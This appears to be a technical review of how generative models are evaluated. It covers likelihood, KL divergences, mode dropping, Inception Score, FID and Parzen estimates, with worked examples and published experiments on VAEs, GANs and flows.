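# Sample quality, density estimation and dropped modes in generative models

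## What a generative model is asked to learn, and what its samples show

A generative model is a statistical model, now almost always a neural network, that learns from examples such as photographs, sentences, recordings or molecules and can then produce new ones. Researchers treat the examples as independent draws from an unknown probability distribution, the data distribution *p*. Training adjusts the network until its distribution, *q*, comes close to *p*. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the trained model can be used to draw new data points and to compute how probable a given data point is.

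Density estimation and sampling are different abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Density estimation means learning how much probability *p* gives to each region of the space of possible examples. Sampling means producing plausible examples. Goodfellow (2017) noted in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that some models report a density for any point, some can only draw samples, and some do both. Ermon and Grover's lecture slides, *Evaluating Generative Models*, list the two as separate tasks that need separate tests. A perfect density estimator would also sample perfectly, since its distribution would be *p*. Inferring a good density from good samples is much riskier, though tempting because anyone can look at a page of samples.

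### Likelihood

The usual score for density estimation is the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to held-out examples, those it did not train on. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) described it as the default measure for image models. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Negated and taken to base 2, the log-likelihood is the average number of bits that an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need to store one example without loss. People who work on images usually divide this by the number of pixels times the number of colour channels to get bits per dimension, where lower is better. A colour picture 32 pixels on a side has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, and raw storage takes 8 bits for each. A model scoring 3 bits per dimension would shrink the picture from 24,576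 bits to 9,216.

The treatment of pixel values matters when comparing published log-likelihoods. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models output a density over continuous values, which can rise without limit. A model could therefore get an arbitrarily high score by placing narrow spikes on the whole numbers. Adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value prevents this. Theis and colleagues showed that the score on the noisy data can never exceed the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model on the original pixels, so spikes can no longer raise the score without limit.

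Maximum likelihood training follows from the score and chooses the parameters that make the training examples as probable as possible. The likelihood of a dataset is a product with one factor per example. Li and Malik (2018) conclude in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that a model trained this way cannot neglect any of the examples, because a single factor near zero greatly reduces the product.

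### Ten modes and two models

A mode is a region where the data distribution concentrates, such as one digit in a set of handwritten numerals, one style of face, or one way of solving a problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that the data have ten modes, each a single outcome with probability 0.1.

Model A gives a probability of 0.08 to each of the ten modes and the remaining 0.2 to junk, meaning outputs that never occur in the data. Model B gives 0.333 to each of three modes and splits the remaining 0.001 evenly among the other seven, about 0.00014 each.

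Somebody who looks at samples will prefer B, because one in five of A's outputs is junk and none of B's are. But A has the higher likelihood. Every real example has probability 0.08 under A, so A's average log-likelihood is ln 0.08, or −2.53 nats. Under B, three real examples in ten have probability 0.333 and the other seven have 0.00014, so the average is −6.53 nats. The best possible average here is ln 0.1, or −2.30 nats.

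The terms precision and recall come from information retrieval. Precision, or fidelity, is the share of a model's output that is plausible under the data distribution. Recall, also called diversity or coverage, is the share of the data distribution that the model can generate. A has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, while B has a precision of 1 and a recall that depends on how literally the definition is read. *CADMA* (2026), a paper on measuring coverage, defines recall as the probability that a real example falls in the model's support, which is the region where the model assigns any probability above zero. B has perfect recall under this definition because it gives each neglected mode a probability of 0.00014. Yet a thousand samples from B would contain, on average, about one item from all seven neglected modes combined. If only the modes that B produces in some quantity count, its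 recall is about 0.3. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) replaced the pair of numbers with a curve, partly to avoid such all-or-nothing answers.

A viewer might notice what B leaves out when the data are ten digits, because anyone who expects ten and sees three will ask where the rest are. With natural images, the viewer has no such list to check against. Suppose the data have 10,000 equally likely modes and a model covers only 3,000 of them, evenly. A sheet of 64 samples would contain, on average, less than one pair from the same mode, so it would look highly varied. Borji (2021) made the general point in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that manual inspection shows image quality directly but is a limited guide to diversity.

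### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the mismatch between two distributions, and it gives different answers depending on which one comes first. Forward KL averages over the data:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Forward KL equals the model's negated average log-likelihood minus the entropy of the data. The entropy is the average of −log p(x), which does not depend on the model, so minimising forward KL is the same as maximising likelihood. In the example the entropy is 2.30 nats, so forward KL is about 0.22 for A (2.53 − 2.30, calculated before rounding) and about 4.2 for B. If a model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, its forward KL is infinite.

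Reverse KL averages over the model's own output:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

Now A's score is infinite, since a fifth of its output has probability zero under the data. B's is about 1.2.

| | Data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each mode | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.333 for three, 0.00014 for seven |
| Junk among samples | none | 1 in 5 | none |
| Average log-likelihood (nats) | −2.30 | −2.53 | −6.53 |
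| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 4.2 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | infinite | 1.2 |

Forward KL penalizes junk samples lightly, and reverse KL penalizes dropped modes lightly. A model that covers all ten modes evenly but produces junk with probability *j* has a forward KL of ln(1/(1 − *j*)). Even at *j* = 0.98 this is 3.9, which is still lower than B's. A model that puts equal weight on *k* of the ten modes and none on the rest has a reverse KL of ln(10/*k*), which is 1.2 for three modes, 0.69 for five and 0.11 for nine. Forward KL is infinite in all three cases.

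In the last set of numbers, reverse KL falls as *k* rises, so it does not favour having few modes, contrary to a common misreading. Goodfellow stressed that a model trained on reverse KL should cover as many modes as it can. The two directions give different results when the model is too simple for the data. Goodfellow illustrated this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. Forward KL yields a wide curve that covers both humps and puts a good deal of probability in the empty middle, while reverse KL yields a narrow curve on either one of the humps. This is why forward KL is called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

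Forward KL is also easier to estimate than reverse KL. It can be estimated, up to the unknown constant, from held-out examples and a model whose probabilities can be computed. Reverse KL requires the probability of the model's outputs under *p*, which nobody knows. The training set can't replace *p* because, as Li and Malik observed, any output that is not an exact copy of a training example has probability zero under the training set. The divergence is therefore infinite or undefined for every model that generates something new.

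Mode-seeking objectives are nonetheless widely used. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that developers tune by reinforcement learning to produce pictures that a separate scoring model rates highly. They interpret this tuning as minimising reverse KL towards a distribution that favours high-reward images, and point out that abandoning a mode brings no direct penalty. This makes it a mode-dropping objective, meaning that a model can score well on it while leaving out part of the distribution.

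### Five families of model

A model's probabilities must sum to one over every possible output, and for images that sum has too many terms to compute. The main families of generative model differ in how they avoid computing it.

Autoregressive models split an example into a sequence and predict each element from the ones before it:

q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a small distribution that is easy to normalise, so the likelihood is exact and developers train on it directly. Language models that predict the next word or word-piece belong to this family. Sampling is slow because it proceeds one element at a time. When Goodfellow wrote, DeepMind's speech model WaveNet needed two minutes of computation to generate one second of audio.

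Flows start from simple random noise *z* and push it through an invertible function to obtain an example *x*. If *r* is the density of the noise, then

log q(x) = log r(z) + log | det(∂z/∂x) |

where the determinant keeps account of how much the function stretches or squeezes space around that point. This likelihood is also exact, and flows too can train by maximum likelihood. In exchange, the designer may use only invertible functions, and in the classic version the noise must have as many dimensions as the data.

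Variational autoencoders, or VAEs, pair an encoder, which maps an example to a distribution over hidden variables *z*, with a decoder, which maps *z* back to an example. The likelihood of an example is an integral over every *z* that could have produced it, and that integral is out of reach. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound:

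log q(x) ≥ E[ log q(x | z) ] − KL( e(z | x) ‖ r(z) )

Here *e* is the encoder's distribution, and the average is over draws from it. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the hidden variables close to simple noise. VAEs have a reputation for blurry pictures, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* attributes to averaging. With the standard Gaussian decoder, the best output for a given *z* is the mean of all the training images that could have led to it. When unrelated images share a region of hidden space, their mean resembles none of them, so the model, like A, puts probability where there are no data.

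Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, do not use an explicit density, and their standard training does not involve likelihood. A generator turns noise into samples, and a discriminator receives both real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. The discriminator is trained to classify the examples correctly, and the generator is trained to make it err. With a perfect discriminator, the generator in the original game would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two KL divergences, one from *p* and one from *q*, each measured to an equal mixture of the two. For the ten-mode data, this divergence is 0.07 for A and 0.34 for B, so minimising it favours A, the model that covers every mode. Goodfellow suspected that GANs left modes out more because of the training procedure than because of the choice of divergence.

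Diffusion models add noise to training examples in many small steps until only noise remains, and train a network to reverse those steps. To generate a sample, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The method has the same structure as a VAE, with the noising process as a fixed encoder, and its training objective also derives from a bound on the log-likelihood. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art generative systems.

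So autoregressive models and flows offer an exact likelihood, VAEs and diffusion models a bound, and GANs neither.

### Two scores computed from samples

When researchers can't report a likelihood, they need a score they can compute from samples alone. Two such scores have dominated work on images, and both rely on Inception, a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

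Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016):

IS = exp( E[ KL( c(y | x) ‖ c(y) ) ] )

In this formula, c(y | x) gives the classifier's label probabilities for a generated image *x*, and c(y) is the average of those probabilities over all generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary between images. Ermon and Grover write it as the product of sharpness and diversity. In the ten-mode example, assume that each mode is one class, and that the classifier is certain about images from every mode but spreads its probability evenly over the classes for junk. Model A then scores 6.3 (sharpness 0.63, diversity 10) and Model B scores 3.0 (sharpness 1, diversity 3.0), while real data would score 10.

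The Inception Score is lower for B than for the real data only because the missing modes are classes. If all ten modes were varieties of a single class, B and the real data would both score 1. Borji notes that the score does not measure variety within a class, and that a model which memorised one image for each ImageNet class would score very well. The formula also uses no real images, so the score does not measure whether the generated labels match those of the real data.

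The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, brings the real images in. Heusel and colleagues proposed it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). One passes real and generated images through Inception and keeps, for each image, the vector of numbers at a late layer. The space of these vectors is the feature space. One then fits a Gaussian to each of the two clouds of vectors and measures the distance between the Gaussians:

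FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

The μs are the means and the Cs the covariance matrices of the real and generated features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. FID requires no labels, is sensitive to slight blur and small artefacts, and, unlike the Inception Score, can detect lost variety within a class.

FID compares only means and covariances. In one dimension, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If half the data are at −1 and half at +1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A standard normal distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, so it gets a perfect FID of zero, even though its density peaks midway between the two points where the data are. Swapping the real and generated images also leaves FID unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a missing mode from an invented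 one.

Sajjadi and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used test images from five of the classes as the reference and real training photographs in place of a model's output, first from one class, then from two, and so on up to ten. FID fell until the two sets had the same five classes, then rose. The sets with four and six classes got similar FIDs, though one was missing a reference class and the other had an extra class. The Inception Score, which doesn't use a reference set, mostly kept rising as classes outside the reference were added. FID is also biased when samples are few, and systematic tests have since found other weaknesses.

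### "Mode dropping" and "mode collapse"

Researchers have not agreed on a name for what B does. Goodfellow defined mode collapse as the generator mapping many different noise inputs to the same output. Borji uses the term to mean producing data from only a few modes. Sajjadi and colleagues write "mode collapse or mode dropping" as though the two were one problem.

Recent papers distinguish mode dropping from mode collapse, but they define the terms differently. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) treats mode dropping as one form of collapse. The other form is a loss of variety within modes that the generator reaches. *CADMA* uses "dropping" for regions with too few generated samples and "collapse" for regions with too many. A region with no generated samples counts as neither, but it lowers the paper's coverage score. *CADMA* acknowledges in a footnote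 that usage varies across prior work.

"Model collapse" is mostly a separate subject from "mode collapse". It refers to what happens to a sequence of models when each trains on data that earlier ones generated. *Position* (2025) annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. One of them, the disappearance or blurring together of real modes, is sometimes also called "mode collapse", according to *Context Collapse* (2026).

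From here on, mode dropping means giving a mode far less probability than it has in the data, or none at all. Li and Malik use the phrase in much the same way. Model B drops seven modes, although it gives each of them a probability slightly above zero. When a researcher uses "mode collapse" for the same thing, we write "mode dropping" instead. We don't use either term for loss of variety within a mode, which we describe in those words.

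## Models constructed to separate samples from likelihood

Models A and B had only ten possible outcomes. With images, sample quality and likelihood can diverge much further. In 2015 Theis and colleagues demonstrated this with two impractical models, one with excellent samples and terrible likelihood and the other the reverse. They also examined the Parzen window estimate, a popular way of estimating likelihood from samples, and found a crude model that scored higher on it than real data.

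### One Gaussian, three objectives

If a model family contains the data distribution and the data are unlimited, most training objectives lead to the same answer, the data distribution itself. They can disagree when the model is too simple, as the two directions of KL did on Goodfellow's two humps. Theis and colleagues compared a wider set of objectives by fitting an isotropic Gaussian, one with the same width in every direction, to data from a mixture of several Gaussians. They did so by minimising forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The last of these compares samples through a similarity function *k*:

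MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here *x* and *x′* are independent draws from the data, and *y* and *y′* are independent draws from the model. MMD is large when examples from the same source resemble each other much more than real examples resemble generated ones.

Forward KL again produced a wide Gaussian, while MMD and Jensen–Shannon each produced one that fitted a single mode well and ignored the rest.

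In the ten-mode example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was lower for Model A, which covers all the modes, so it doesn't always favour dropping modes. Whether it does depends on how much junk the model must produce to cover everything. In a similar one-dimensional experiment in *f-GAN* (2016), the best-fitting Gaussian had its mean at 1.01 under forward KL, 1.58 under reverse KL and 1.31 under Jensen–Shannon, about halfway between the other two.

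The experiment also does not show that GANs drop modes. Theis and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence using a known data density, which nobody has for photographs, and they warned that what a GAN optimises in practice can be very different from that divergence.

The better fit depends on how the model will be used. A compression scheme must assign a reasonable probability to every plausible image because it may have to encode any of them, but a program that fills a hole in a photograph may need only one plausible answer.

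### Great samples, poor likelihood

The simplest model with great samples is a lookup table that stores the training images and returns one at random. Its samples are real images, but it gives probability zero to any test image that isn't in the table, so its test log-likelihood is minus infinity.

That might look like a technicality, which a little smoothing would cure. Theis and colleagues therefore also considered a table that adds faint Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε to each of its *N* stored images *xₙ*:

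q(x) = (1/N) Σₙ N(x; xₙ, ε²I)

Every image now has a positive density, but usually a minuscule one. Suppose the images are 32 by 32 colour pictures, each with 3,072 values between 0 and 255, and ε is one grey level, which no viewer would notice. If a test picture differs from every stored picture by at least 40 grey levels per value (root mean square), its log-density is below −2.4 million nats. A model that outputs static, with every value equally likely, scores about −17,000. Raising ε to 40 would bring the table's score up to about −15,700, slightly better than static, but would make its samples visibly noisy.

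The stored images can also be shifted or otherwise transformed versions of the training images, which makes the copying harder to spot.

### Great likelihood, poor samples

Van den Oord arrived at the opposite construction while trying to understand how models with high likelihood could produce poor samples. For his doctoral thesis, *Deep architectures for feature extraction and generative modeling* (2015), he trained deep Gaussian mixture models on CIFAR-10. The best one had a test log-likelihood of 6,384 nats, against 5,372 for NICE, an early flow, and 4,893 for a single Gaussian. (The numbers are positive because they are log-densities, which can exceed zero.) Yet the samples from these models looked cloudy and had no strong edges. He therefore considered an extreme case, first published with Joni Dambre.

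Let *p* now stand for an excellent density model, and *q* for a terrible one such as white noise. Build a third model that uses *p* one time in a hundred and *q* the rest of the time:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Ninety-nine samples in a hundred are noise. But *q*(x) can't be negative, so dropping the second term can only make the right-hand side smaller:

log m(x) ≥ log[0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

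Since ln 100 ≈ 4.61, the mixture's log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below that of *p*, however bad *q* is. This is the penalty for junk from the ten-mode example, ln(1/(1 − *j*)), with *j* = 0.99.

With ten outcomes, 4.61 nats is a large loss, worse than Model B's shortfall of 4.2. With images it is negligible, because log *p*(x) grows in proportion to the number of dimensions while log 100 stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, the best deep mixture and the single Gaussian were 1,491 nats apart. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to show in a result rounded to two decimal places. Van den Oord concluded that over-generalising, or giving probability to things that don't occur, lowers a model's likelihood far less than overfitting does.

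If *q* is the smoothed lookup table instead of noise, the mixture produces convincing pictures at least 99% of the time and still loses at most 4.61 nats. So anyone with a good density model can get realistic samples with very little loss in likelihood. Someone looking at a sheet of 64 samples from such a mixture would learn almost nothing about *p*, the component responsible for the good likelihood, because more than half of such sheets would contain no sample from *p*.

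### The noisy mixture at work

Log-likelihood can be a useful measure even though a noise generator scores so highly on it. Theis and colleagues pointed out that the noisy mixture could still be very good at tasks other than generating images.

Suppose the task is to predict *y* from a given image *x*, where *y* might be a class label or some missing pixels. The mixture's prediction combines those of its two parts:

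m(y | x) = α p(y | x) + (1 − α) q(y | x)

The weight α is the probability that *p* rather than *q* produced the image, given what the image looks like:

α = σ( ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99 )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before the image is observed, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of *q*. A real photograph reverses these odds because its density is far higher under *p* than under white noise. A gap of 4.6 nats in log-density would make the two parts equally likely, and a gap of 20 nats would put α at 0.9999998. For real images the gap can be thousands of nats, so the mixture classifies, removes noise and fills in missing regions almost exactly as *p* would.

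The argument requires the observed part of the image to be informative. If only a few pixels are visible, the gap might be too small to overcome the initial odds.

### Parzen window estimates

Researchers couldn't compute the likelihood of a GAN directly, so many of them estimated it from samples. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, describe the procedure and credit it to earlier work by Breuleux and colleagues:

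1. Draw a set of samples s₁, …, sₙ from the model.
2. Place a Gaussian of width σ (now a standard deviation) on each sample and average them to get a density, f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; sᵢ, σ²I).
3. Compute the average log-density of the test images under *f*.

Researchers choose σ by trying several values on a validation set. The density *f* is the same as the smoothed lookup table, except that it uses generated images instead of stored ones.

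*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GANs, used this estimate as its main numerical evidence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225 nats, while the best of the three older models it was compared with scored 214. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the method works poorly in high dimensions but knew of no better one.

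It fails in two ways. First, the estimate can be far from the true log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues tested it on a Gaussian fitted to 6 by 6 pixel image patches, for which they could compute the true value, and found that getting close would take an infeasible number of samples. Bengio and colleagues had a similar problem with a refined estimator that averages the model's own conditional distributions and so needs no σ. They proved that its average can't exceed the true log-likelihood. On black-and-white MNIST, with 150,000 samples, it gave −325 nats for a deep belief network, an older kind of layered model. Annealed importance sampling, which estimates likelihood by moving in small steps from a simple distribution to the model's, gave −57.

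That comparison also included a restricted Boltzmann machine and a deep Boltzmann machine. Annealed importance sampling ranked the deep belief network first and the deep Boltzmann machine last, and the sample-based estimator reversed the order. Bengio and colleagues attributed the low estimates partly to the sampling procedure, which moves slowly between modes in well-trained models. They also warned that annealed importance sampling tends to overestimate likelihood, so its figures aren't an exact reference.

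The second failure of the Parzen estimate is that it can score a bad model above the true distribution, so it is unreliable even for ranking models. Theis and colleagues ran k-means on the MNIST training set, choosing 10,000 centres to keep the squared distances from the images to their nearest centres small. Their model picked a centre at random 10,000 times with replacement, so only about 6,300 different centres would have appeared. These samples scored 313 nats, while real training images used in their place scored 243. The true log-likelihood of the k-means model is minus infinity, as it is for any lookup table.

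The way the estimate is calculated may explain this. *Information Theoretic-Learning Auto-Encoder* (2016) reports a σ of 0.16 on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. At that width, a sample's log-density at a test image falls by about 19.5 nats for each unit of squared distance between them, so the nearest sample usually dominates the average. The score then depends almost entirely on how far test images are from their nearest samples, and k-means minimises this kind of distance. A centre that averages several similar digits lacks the peculiarities of each, so it can be closer to a new digit than another real digit is.

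| Source of the samples | Parzen estimate on MNIST (nats) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 225 | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Real training images | 243 | Theis and colleagues |
| Moment matching network with autoencoder | 282 | Theis and colleagues |
| Information-theoretic autoencoder | 300 | *Information Theoretic-Learning Auto-Encoder* |
| k-means centres | 313 | Theis and colleagues |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 340 | *Information Theoretic-Learning Auto-Encoder* |

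Using more samples doesn't fix this problem. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) reported estimates from 10 million samples as well as the usual 10,000, to get a tighter lower bound. But the Parzen estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the likelihood of a blurred version of the model. The blurred version can score far higher than the model itself, as the k-means example shows.

Theis and colleagues advised against Parzen estimates unless an application specifically calls for that loss, but researchers kept using them for some time. *Adversarial Data Programming* (2018) reported 344 nats on MNIST as evidence that its model outperformed its competitors, though real images had scored about 100 nats less in the 2015 test. According to Borji, later work found annealed importance sampling to be two orders of magnitude more accurate than Parzen estimates, which made likelihood comparisons between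 trained GANs practical.

### Showing the nearest training images

A model that copies its training set produces excellent samples, so researchers often print each sample next to the most similar training image. Goodfellow and colleagues did this to show that their GAN hadn't memorised the data. If the two images differ, the reader is supposed to conclude that the model has learned something more general.

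The nearest-neighbour check usually measures similarity by Euclidean distance between pixel values, which can change substantially when an image shifts slightly. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked up the nearest original window. In one of their examples, a two-pixel shift, barely visible to a person, made the search return a different picture. A model that stores shifted copies of its training images can therefore pass the check. Distances that better match human perception would help, as would showing several neighbours instead of one.

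Better distances won't reveal dropped modes, though. Suppose that Model B's three modes are three styles of face, and that it draws a new face every time. Each sample is similar but not identical to its nearest training image, so B passes the nearest-neighbour check. Because the check starts from generated images and looks for real ones, it misses the other seven styles, which B almost never generates. Van den Oord described the same possibility, a system whose good-looking samples don't closely resemble any training image but never include patterns found in the validation images. Looking at more samples helps little when there are vastly more plausible images than anyone could inspect.

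### From constructed models to trained ones

The lookup table has good samples but poor likelihood, and the noisy mixture has good likelihood but poor samples, so neither property implies the other. Theis and colleagues went further and called the two criteria "largely independent", which two counterexamples can't establish. Whether likelihood and sample quality correlate among the models people actually train is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which models one compares.

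They themselves cited evidence that models with higher likelihood tend to produce more convincing samples. In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) showed people two mosaics, each made of 64 tiny greyscale patches, and asked which came from real photographs. The researchers had made the other mosaic by rearranging the content of real patches in ways that left their joint probability under a given model unchanged. People were right 96% of the time for the model with the lowest likelihood. As likelihood rose, the figure fell to 94%, 71%, 67% and, for the best model, about 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

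This result has limits. The patches were only a few pixels across, and the ordering disappeared when Gerhard and colleagues reduced them to pure black and white. All the models had also been fitted by minimising forward KL, and Theis and colleagues cautioned that the correlation might vanish with other objectives or even with another set of models. The samples may have been informative because the models were trained on likelihood.

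Among recent diffusion models the two criteria often conflict. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), which still treats average log-likelihood as the standard measure, notes that models with better likelihood often have slightly worse FID. The gap can be large. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, compared EDM, a diffusion model aimed at image quality, with VDM, one aimed at likelihood. Lower is better in both columns:

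| CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| Merged model | 2.63 | 2.01 |

The difference of 0.57 bits per dimension between EDM and VDM is about 1,200 nats per image, and much of it comes from detail that people hardly see. Likelihood is very sensitive to the fine statistics of pixel values, which a diffusion model determines in its last, low-noise steps, after it has formed the overall structure of the picture. Esfandiari and colleagues therefore used EDM for the high-noise steps and VDM for the low-noise ones, without retraining either. The merged model had a slightly better FID than EDM and a slightly better likelihood than VDM. On ImageNet32, a more varied set of small photographs, a merged model matched VDM's likelihood and had a better FID than either original model. The conflict between the two scores in existing models therefore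 doesn't prove that a developer has to choose between them. FID also worsens when a model loses variety, so these figures don't isolate how plausible the images are.

Theis and colleagues recommended evaluating a model for its intended application. A model for lossless compression should be judged by likelihood, and one for classification or filling in missing pixels by its performance on that task. If the purpose is to make pictures, judging them by eye is appropriate. The data distribution would at least do very well on such a test, which it doesn't when scored with Parzen estimates.

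Judging realism automatically is difficult even with a good density model. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a program that simulates tosses of a coin slightly biased towards heads. The most probable sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw the program print it would suspect a bug.

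## One network trained two ways: by likelihood and against a discriminator

Theis and colleagues built their counterexamples by hand, which left open whether ordinary training also produces models with good samples but poor likelihood, or the reverse. Comparing a published GAN with a published VAE doesn't settle this, because the two usually differ in their networks as well as their objectives. In 2016 and 2017, three groups each trained the same generator network both by likelihood (or a bound on it) and against a discriminator, then measured the likelihood of the resulting models.

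### Estimating the likelihood of a GAN

A GAN's generator adds no randomness beyond its noise vector *z*. If *z* has 10 entries and the image has 784 pixels, all the images the generator can make lie on a 10-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. This surface has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The density is infinite on the surface and zero everywhere else, so nearly every test image gets a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

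Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, avoided this by adding Gaussian noise of a fixed width to each generated image, as Parzen estimates do. The noise thickens the surface, and the likelihood of an image becomes

q(x) = ∫ r(z) q(x | z) dz

where *r* is the density of the noise vectors and q(x | z) is a Gaussian centred on the image that the generator makes from *z*. Averaging q(x | z) over random draws of *z* gives the Parzen estimate, which is unreliable because hardly any random *z* produces an image close to *x*. Annealed importance sampling moves towards the few that do:

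1. Draw *z* from *r*. Set a weight *w* to 1 and a number β to 0.
2. Increase β by a small amount δ, and multiply *w* by q(x | z)^δ.
3. Move *z* by a random step that leaves the distribution proportional to r(z) q(x | z)^β unchanged. As β grows, this distribution shifts towards noise vectors whose images resemble *x*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The expected value of the final weight is exactly q(x), but the logarithm of the estimate tends to be too low. Bengio and colleagues warned of the opposite error for Boltzmann machines, because there the method estimates a constant in the denominator of the likelihood. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 steps and 16 runs for each image.

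They also checked the result with a second estimate that errs in the opposite direction. When the model generated *x*, they knew a *z* that produced it. Running the procedure backwards from that *z* gives an unbiased estimate of 1/q(x), and so an estimate of log q(x) that tends to be too high. The gap between the two estimates of log q(x) bounds the error. It was about 10 nats for one of the six networks they tested and at most 1.5 nats for the others. The check works only on generated images, so the accuracy on real images is extrapolated.

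### Six networks on handwritten digits

Wu and colleagues used two generator networks, a small one with 10 noise variables and a larger one with 50. They trained each on MNIST as a VAE, as a GAN and as a moment matching network, which minimises MMD. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats.

| Network | Annealed estimate, test images | Annealed estimate, training images | Parzen estimate, test images |
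|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 648 | 300 |
| Moment matching-50 | 593 | 607 | 277 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 347 | 260 |
| Moment matching-10 | 347 | 359 | 263 |

On test images, each VAE's log-likelihood is between 359 and 398 nats higher than those of the other networks of its size. Most of this gap disappears in the Parzen estimate, which also ranks VAE-10 above VAE-50, although VAE-10's log-likelihood is almost 300 nats lower.

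Wu and colleagues also compared samples from GAN-10, from GAN-50 after 200 passes through the data, and from GAN-50 after 1,000 passes. They found it hard to see any difference between the three sets, even though the log-likelihoods were 329, 544 and 626 nats respectively.

The GANs had not memorised their training data. A model that memorises should do much better on training images than on test images, but for GAN-50 the difference was only 21 nats, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. For VAE-50 the difference was 307 nats, so the model with the best test likelihood also overfitted the most.

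GAN-50 neglected some digits. Among 100 samples there were 37 ones and a single 2, where the data would give about ten of each. But this can't explain the 364-nat gap between GAN-50 and VAE-50, because a dropped mode that anyone could find by counting barely changes the likelihood. If a model makes a class ten times too rare, the log-likelihood of each image in that class falls by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the other images lose nothing.

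To look for finer gaps, Wu and colleagues took a real image, used annealed importance sampling to find a noise vector that could plausibly have produced it, and ran the generator on that vector. The VAEs reproduced the images almost perfectly. The GANs and moment matching networks failed on some of them, including images from their own training set. GAN-10 turned many training 2s into a 1, 4, 7, 8 or 9. GAN-50 returned a 2 each time, though sometimes in a different style. VAE-10 has the same generator network as GAN-10 and reproduced all the 2s, so GAN-10's failures came from its training and not from a limit of the network.

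The added noise might have disadvantaged the GANs, since only the VAEs had trained with it. Wu and colleagues therefore chose the best noise width separately for every image, an advantage no real model could have. The GANs and moment matching networks gained between 39 and 91 nats, far less than the gap between them and the VAEs. The absolute numbers still depend heavily on the noise. A VAE that set its own noise level for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats.

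### Generators that run backwards

An invertible generator, as in a flow, makes the added noise unnecessary. Every image comes from exactly one *z*, so the output isn't confined to a surface. The flow formula then gives the exact likelihood, however the generator was trained. If the generator shrinks a small region around *z* to a hundredth of its volume, the density at the resulting image is a hundred times the density at *z*. Flows such as Real NVP use layers whose matrix of derivatives is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries and is quick to compute.

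Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, trained Real NVPs on small photographs of celebrities, once by maximum likelihood and once as a Wasserstein GAN. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that learns to give real images high values and generated images low ones, with a limit on how steeply the values may change. The difference between the average values for real and generated images estimates the distance.

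The adversarial version produced more coherent faces, but its likelihood was worse than that of a model that gives every possible image the same density. Such a model would score 8 bits per dimension, and the likelihood version scored 4.27. The adversarial version gave low density to all 19,867 validation images, so a few odd pictures don't explain its poor likelihood.

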